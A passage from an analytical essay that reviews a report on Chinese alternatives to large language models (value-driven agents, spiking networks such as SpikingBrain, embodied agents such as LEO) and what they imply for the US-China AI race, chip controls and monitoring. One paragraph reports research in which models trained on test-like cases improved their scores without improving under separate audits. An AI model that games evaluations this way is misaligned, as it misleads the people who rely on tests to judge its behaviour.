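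But a value function also has to generalise, giving sensible scores to situations its designers never imagined, and the agent must recognise each situation correctly before it can score it. Peng and colleagues ask whether a household robot should obey a small child who wants sharp scissors. Placing a high value on human safety helps somewhat, but the robot still has to recognise that the person is a small child and the scissors are sharp, and then weigh the danger against obedience. If it learned to recognise children from examples, it may fail on a child unlike any it has seen. If the designers write rules instead, the rules will miss some cases because, as Peng and colleagues themselves point out, any set of rules is finite.

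Peng and colleagues don't claim to have avoided this problem. They say an AGI might learn its values from people's preferences and feedback, which is close to how developers already tune LLMs. They also consider it "essential" to have separate systems that constrain what the value-driven AGI does. The January report therefore contrasts external guardrails and internal values too sharply, since BIGAI's own researchers want both. The one real advantage of an explicit value function would be that engineers could read and change it, but they couldn't do this with the implicit values that the paper also allows.

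Later research on LLMs has had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from facing it. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Hannas and colleagues were therefore right that such training isn't guaranteed to work, but too pessimistic in doubting that values can be trained into an LLM at all. Value-driven agents also need to be tested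 on dilemmas their designers didn't prepare them for.

### Brain-inspired AI

Zhu starts from what a mind does. Brain-inspired AI starts from what a mind is made of, and above all from the way neurons signal. In an ordinary artificial network, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a number, every time the network runs. A unit in a spiking network keeps a running total and stays silent until the total reaches a threshold. Then it sends a pulse, and the total drops. A common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, follows the rule

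vₜ₊₁ = λvₜ − θsₜ + xₜ₊₁

Here v is the running total, x is the incoming signal and θ is the threshold. The value of s is 1 if the unit has just fired and 0 if it hasn't. The factor λ is a little below 1, so the total leaks away over time. With λ at 0.9, a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 0.4, the total goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, and the unit fires at the third step. A stronger input would make it fire sooner, so the timing of a pulse carries information about the input's strength.

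The attraction is energy. A silent unit needs almost no computing, and since a pulse is simply there or not there, a suitable chip can add weights instead of multiplying by them. Xu and Poo (2023), in *Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence*, point out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. (Mu-ming Poo is the name under which Pu Muming publishes in English.)

Xu and Pu would also like networks to learn more as brains do. Backpropagation has to carry the error back from the output through every layer, while the rules that Xu and Pu propose rely more on what happens at or near each connection:

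- *Spike-timing-dependent plasticity* strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and typically weakens it when the order is reversed.
- *Self-organised propagation* lets a change at one synapse spread to others.
- *Neuromodulators*, chemicals such as dopamine, act on many synapses at once and alter how readily they change.
- *Memory-storage rules* determine which changes last and which fade.

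Xu and Pu suggest that engineers could merge these rules with conventional training and keep the core principle of backpropagation. They hope this would make LLMs more efficient and flexible. They also write that LLMs "point to a feasible approach for developing AGI", and that nobody has yet found an upper limit to what LLMs can do. The January report quotes their criticism but omits these two statements.

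At CASIA, Zeng Yi's group has taken a purer approach. *BrainCog* (2022) presents the group's software for building AI and simulating the brain with spiking networks. It draws on work that includes spiking networks that compose melodies in a given style, reason about causes, help a robot recognise itself, and model what other agents believe. The range is impressive, but these are separate models for separate problems, and a general system would have to combine them.

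Other CASIA researchers, including Xu, have focused on scale. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) presented models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They started with Alibaba's LLM Qwen2.5-7B, changed its design, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, which they estimate is roughly 2 percent of the data needed to train a comparable model from scratch.

These models keep little of the biology. Pan and colleagues removed the leak because its dynamics make training harder and less stable. Their "spikes" come from dividing each internal value by a threshold and rounding to a whole number, so a value of 2.3 with a threshold of 0.8 becomes three spikes. The program can spread those spikes out in time when the model runs on a suitable chip. During training, it computes the changes to the weights in the conventional way, as if the rounding step weren't there. It uses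 none of the learning rules that Xu proposed with Pu.

The best-known result is that the 7-billion-parameter model begins its answer to a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times faster than an ordinary transformer. The speedup comes from how the model processes earlier text, not from its spikes. An ordinary transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the text quadruples the work. SpikingBrain-7B alternates between using the last few thousand tokens and using a compressed running summary, so its work grows only in proportion to the text. Pan and colleagues liken the summary to human memory, but engineers also use these shortcuts in models without spikes. The spikes can reduce power use, since about 69 percent of the possible pulses never occur, but ordinary AI chips can't take full advantage of that.

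The successor, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), followed in April 2026. It converted another Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B, and kept an average of more than 95 percent of its performance on general benchmarks. In simulations of a specialised chip, the spiking version used 46.5 percent less power than ordinary 8-bit arithmetic at the same speed. These useful savings address Xu and Pu's complaint about energy. They don't show that a brain-like design reasons or learns better than an LLM, because the conversion was meant to preserve what the LLM could already do.

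### Alternatives with LLMs inside

Like SpikingBrain, LEO, an embodied agent from BIGAI, has an LLM at its core. Hannas and colleagues include LEO among their 24 examples of research on the problems that keep LLMs from AGI. Zhu is one of its authors, though the January report's shortened author list omits the name. In *An Embodied Generalist Agent in 3D World*, Huang, Yong and colleagues (2023) name the use of a pretrained LLM as one of their two leading design principles. They froze the original parameters of Vicuna-7B and trained about 142 million others, some 2 percent of the total.

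LEO takes in text, images and three-dimensional scans as tokens. The researchers also assigned each possible action to a rarely used text token, so LEO steers a robot arm by predicting the next token. It answered questions about rooms, navigated and moved objects, and beat earlier specialised systems on most of the tasks the researchers tried. Its performance followed a scaling law.

Even much of LEO's training data came from ChatGPT, which wrote questions and answers about rooms from lists of the objects in them. In a sample of counting questions, ChatGPT's first answers were right only 57 percent of the time. Asking it to name the relevant objects before answering raised this to 78 percent, and checking the answers against the lists raised it to 100. This modestly supports grounding, since a record of what was in the room caught the errors, but the LLM was still the source of most of the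 language.

Chinese policymakers and researchers also link embodied AI to large models. In 2023 China's industry ministry told developers of humanoid robots to begin with a robot "brain" based on large models. Pu has said that an LLM "can serve as the brain of the robot", and Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi calls embodied AI the next step for large language models. In Wuhan, the project that runs alongside Zhu's simulator relies on Zidong Taichu, a large multimodal model that CASIA and Huawei helped develop.

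Whether this reliance matters depends on how LLMs fall short. If they only need a body or a cheaper way to run, then robots controlled by LLMs and models like SpikingBrain are sensible approaches. If LLMs are a dead end, most of these projects share the problem, and China's remaining alternatives are those that could do without LLMs, such as Zeng's spiking networks and parts of Zhu's programme. That work has the furthest to go. Pan and colleagues, who built the 76-billion-parameter SpikingBrain, say that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training.

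## What the report implies for the idea of a US-China race

Hannas and colleagues use China's other routes to challenge the way Americans usually picture their competition with China. Their argument has four premises:

1. Observers measure the race to AGI by data, chips, talent, energy and benchmark scores, as if both countries were competing in the same arena.
2. Influential Chinese scientists are pursuing other routes, and the state backs them.
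3. One of these routes may reach AGI where LLMs stall.
4. Western developers have concentrated so heavily on LLMs that they could not switch quickly.

The authors conclude that the usual measure is "dangerously misleading", and they base their recommendations on funding and monitoring on this.

"Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models" disputes how the US-China race is measured, but still treats it as a race. Its chapter criticising the current measure is titled "Managing a China First-Mover Advantage", and the report suggests that the breadth of China's approach may help it "in the race to achieve GAI". In the interview with Kuo, Hannas and Chang said that both sides "are talking the same endgame". A reader who accepts the argument should therefore worry more about the race, since China could be ahead on a route that nobody in Washington is measuring.

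LLMs had not stalled by late 2026, so another route is less likely to overtake them than it seemed in January 2025. The other premises depend on what governments and companies are doing.

### State backing for other routes

The January report's main evidence is a set of measures that Beijing's city government issued in May 2023. Items 7 to 11 deal with general AI technology. Items 7 to 10 concern LLMs, covering their algorithms, training data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware. Item 11 is about "exploring new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired AI. The city was adding other routes to a programme that was still mostly about LLMs.

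In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former vice minister of science, said that China must explore general AI "in multiple ways". A month later Beijing's Haidian district, home to about 1,300 AI companies, published a three-year plan for embodied AI. The speech and the district plan are signs of official interest, but they don't amount to a national programme.

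National support became clearer after the report came out. Hannas and colleagues note in their December 2025 study that Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report for the first time in March 2025. That October, the Party's Central Committee made it a target for accelerated development. The five-year plan of March 2026 encouraged work on multimodal, agentic and embodied AI and "swarm intelligence", and in the same sentence called for exploring pathways to AGI. A separate sentence promoted large models. Zilan Qian interprets these as separate tracks in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026). But developers build most multimodal systems and agents on large models, so the tracks overlap a good deal.

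The January report says that "significant resources" go to alternative routes but doesn't give a figure for the spending, and the Wuhan report says only that large models account for "a significant part" of China's AI investment. In February 2025 Beijing's city government set a goal of an embodied AI industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion), which is a target for the industry's size rather than a budget. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that provinces are directing investment to embodied AI companies, but even a total would combine spending on AGI research with spending on better factory robots.

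China does back several routes to AGI, but it is unknown whether it backs the alternatives more heavily than the United States does, relative to each country's support for LLMs. The claim of a Chinese advantage depends on that comparison, and company counts are no substitute for it. Haidian had more than 90 developers of large models in early 2024 and 297 embodied AI companies by late 2025, but such counts give a small start-up the same weight as a large company.

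### China's effort on LLMs

Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that China is also making a "prodigious effort" to build LLMs, which has since become harder to treat as a side issue. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, Chen and Gu (2026) begin their account of China's strength in AI with Kimi K3, an openly released LLM from Moonshot AI. They point out that its 2.8 trillion parameters make it the largest open model in the world. The January report describes counting parameters as an American habit and says size plays "only a subsidiary role" in the alternatives China is pursuing.

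Chinese developers also work to learn from American LLMs through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model.

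A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, also crediting advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that borrowing also goes the other way, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

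So the two countries do compete on LLMs, even if China is also pursuing other routes. It would be fairer to call the usual measure "incomplete" than "dangerously misleading". Distillation does show one way that counting chips can mislead, because a developer can gain abilities that someone else paid most of the computing bill to create. But this happens within the LLM route and has nothing to do with brain-inspired or embodied AI.

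### Could Western developers change course?

Hannas and colleagues quote Chollet's complaint that LLMs have "sucked the oxygen out of the room" and argue that commercial interests have already made it harder for American academics to pursue anything else. They are probably right that money and talent have gone to LLMs, but that doesn't mean Western developers would be slow to change.

"Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models" cites AlphaGo, the first neural network to beat human champions at Go, as evidence that brain-inspired AI can produce breakthroughs. But AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. Google DeepMind and World Labs, both American-backed, are now building world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. Qian points out that world models are central to many Chinese plans for AGI, so Western developers have already started on one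 of the main alternatives to large language models.

Robotics is a better case for the premise. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after Shanghai's July AI conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) call China's advantage in robot hardware and supply chains real, durable and underestimated in Washington. Companies can copy a new algorithm from a published paper, but they need years to build a network of motor and sensor suppliers. Yet Graylin thinks the real constraint on Chinese robots is software, training and the control of movement. And according to MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026), China's humanoid robot makers depend on Nvidia's chips and software. If robots turned out to be the route to AGI, American companies would be short of factories but would have ample computing power for training the robots.

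The January report's last argument for a Chinese advantage is an analogy with solar panels. Early this century, the Chinese government decided to make the country a world leader in solar power. Its policies and investments led to innovation and economies of scale, and China now makes at least 75 percent of the world's panels. Hannas and colleagues suggest that China could repeat this success by investing in alternatives to LLMs.

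But solar panels already worked when China made its decision. Silicon solar cells had existed since the 1950s, and China made them better and cheaper on an enormous scale. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on technology in the five-year plan writes that Chinese manufacturers can now produce 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, about three times the 315 gigawatts that China added in its record year. Nobody yet knows which alternative design for AGI would work, so China doesn't have one to mass-produce.

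LLMs are the route to AGI that most resembles solar panels, because developers have a working recipe and can forecast some of the gains from scaling it up. The analogy also fits robot manufacturing. It gives the report's case some support, since a government can pay for work that won't make a profit for years. But patience helps research most when the government also funds several approaches and drops the ones that fail, and solar is an example of backing one proven technology.

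At a summit in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, drew a different lesson from Chinese manufacturing. In a remark quoted by High Capacity, he said that once someone has validated a technical path, Chinese teams can "rapidly replicate" it and sometimes do better, which would be a second-mover advantage. If Yao is right about how easily AI methods spread, other countries might also soon copy a Chinese breakthrough on another route.

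### What Beijing wants

Talk of a race also implies that China's leaders are trying to reach AGI first. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, believes they are. His *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) traces this goal from the 2017 national AI plan through the founding of BIGAI to an April 2025 Shanghai programme that treats embodied and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of AGI. That same month, Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. Johnson argues that frontier research and everyday applications support each other in this strategy, so a plan full of factory uses is not evidence that the Party is indifferent to AGI.

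Hannas and colleagues also make that last point, and it is a good one. But Johnson also finds AGI where officials didn't mention it. He writes that a 2018 speech by Xi presupposed AGI ambitions "even if the term itself was not used". He also says the government's August 2025 "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark. If a plan counts as evidence whether or not it mentions AGI, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

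Kyle Chan, who writes High Capacity, draws the opposite conclusion from some of the same documents. Johnson treats the 2017 plan's phrase about general AI models and theories as a core research target, while Chan calls it a passing mention. Chan also notes that the AI+ plan makes no direct reference to AGI. Because words are such poor evidence, he proposes watching for three things that Beijing would do differently if it were racing, none of which it was doing in February 2026: import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, pool computing power under central control, and stop its companies from giving away their best models.

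The policy on open models has since shifted. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) described talks about such curbs between the authorities and companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that in October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them over the internet. Within days, a state media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

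Beijing is therefore asserting control over open models but hasn't closed them. A government might do this with any valuable technology, so it's at most modest evidence of a race. The chip indicator has also become harder to interpret. Graylin writes that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they access through partners outside China. Import figures don't include that computing power.

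Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke go further than Chan. In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), they argue that American companies are racing one another and using the threat of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. As their main evidence about China, they say that most of its influential policy advisers see today's AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. They infer that China is in no hurry, while Hannas and colleagues infer from similar doubts that China is racing by another route. The doubts are consistent with both conclusions, and figures on spending, which are missing, would help more than further quotations in deciding between them.

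The essay's claim that China has no crash programme for AGI is better supported than what it says about Chinese companies, several of which openly name AGI as their goal. A later piece in The Wire China describes the release of Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as a shock to people who thought Chinese labs weren't focused on the frontier.

Qian's account fits the evidence best. It describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that everything depends on it. The push for AGI comes mostly from scientists and companies, who present their research in terms of official goals such as industrial growth. Many of them imagine AGI as a system that learns by acting in the physical world, and they expect it to take much longer than the few months or years that American executives predict. CNAS likewise finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but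 is not its "North Star".

Many American developers expect to reach AGI by automating AI research, starting with programming. Qian points out that Chinese labs are doing the same kind of work without describing it that way. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither mentioned "recursive self-improvement", the usual American term for AI that builds better AI. China could make rapid progress along the American route whatever its leaders believe about AGI.

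### Chip controls and limits on computing

Hannas and colleagues make no recommendation about export controls, so any implications for that policy must be inferred from their argument. American controls are meant to leave Chinese developers with fewer advanced chips, and therefore with less computing power and weaker models. If another route to AGI needed much less computing power, the controls would barely slow work on it and might even encourage it. Qian argues that the chip shortage gives Chinese researchers a reason to favour theories of AGI in which computing power isn't decisive. If Qian is right, the further restrictions Washington announced in November 2026 strengthen the diversification that the January report warns about.

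An international agreement to limit or monitor large training runs would face the same difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a dangerous LLM takes 1,000 units of computing, that an ordinary commercial model takes 50, and that inspectors check every project that uses 500 or more. A brain-inspired system that became just as dangerous with 20 units would not be checked. Lowering the limit to 20 would catch it, but inspectors would then have to check every ordinary model too. Each country would also have reason to suspect the other of working below the limit.

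CNAS recommends that the United States track performance thresholds for frontier systems as well as the inputs to AGI. Performance tests work on systems of any design, but a system has to exist before anyone can test it, and a country can prevent outsiders from testing it by keeping it secret. Counting chips can give earlier warning, but only for routes to AGI that need a lot of them.

Chip controls are more effective if the alternatives depend on large models, as most now do. Graylin describes robot software and training as the part of Chinese robotics most exposed to limits on computing. He also reports that practitioners say Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leaders. He concludes that the controls do hinder China at the frontier, but that its workarounds are becoming permanent.

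But developers who need a large model don't have to train it themselves. SpikingBrain, for example, was built from a finished Alibaba model. Anyone can do the same with a model whose parameters are already public, and later chip restrictions cannot undo its release. Chip controls would therefore slow the next generation of large models more than the robots and brain-inspired systems built from the current one. An agreement to monitor large training runs would still cover the most expensive step, but it would miss much of the work done after training.

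### Funding and monitoring

The proposal to fund several approaches withstands most of these objections because it is a hedge. The case for it doesn't depend on China either. Brain-inspired AI isn't a better bet just because Chinese laboratories are investing in it, though their results can show that a route is working.

The January report doesn't specify how much to spend, which approaches to choose, or when to give up on one. An endnote cites an estimate that venture capitalists put more than $36 billion into generative AI in 2023, so public money would do the most good in work that companies neglect, such as academic research that won't soon lead to a product. By December 2025, Hannas and colleagues had softened the recommendation, asking the United States and its allies to "consider broader approaches" beyond scaling up LLMs.

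"Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models" acknowledges that a few analysts who read Chinese, plus occasional goodwill visits, give only a partial view of what China is doing. It calls for a much larger monitoring effort, shared among allies, that would also benchmark Chinese claims. This is the more valuable of the report's two recommendations, because independent tests could show whether an alternative route works, which statements of intent can't.

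Qian's examples suggest a different way to monitor China's progress toward AGI. A literature search like the one in the January report would probably miss a company that was automating its own programming without mentioning AGI. Analysts would learn more by tracking what Chinese systems can do, how much computing power they use, and how much money each route receives.
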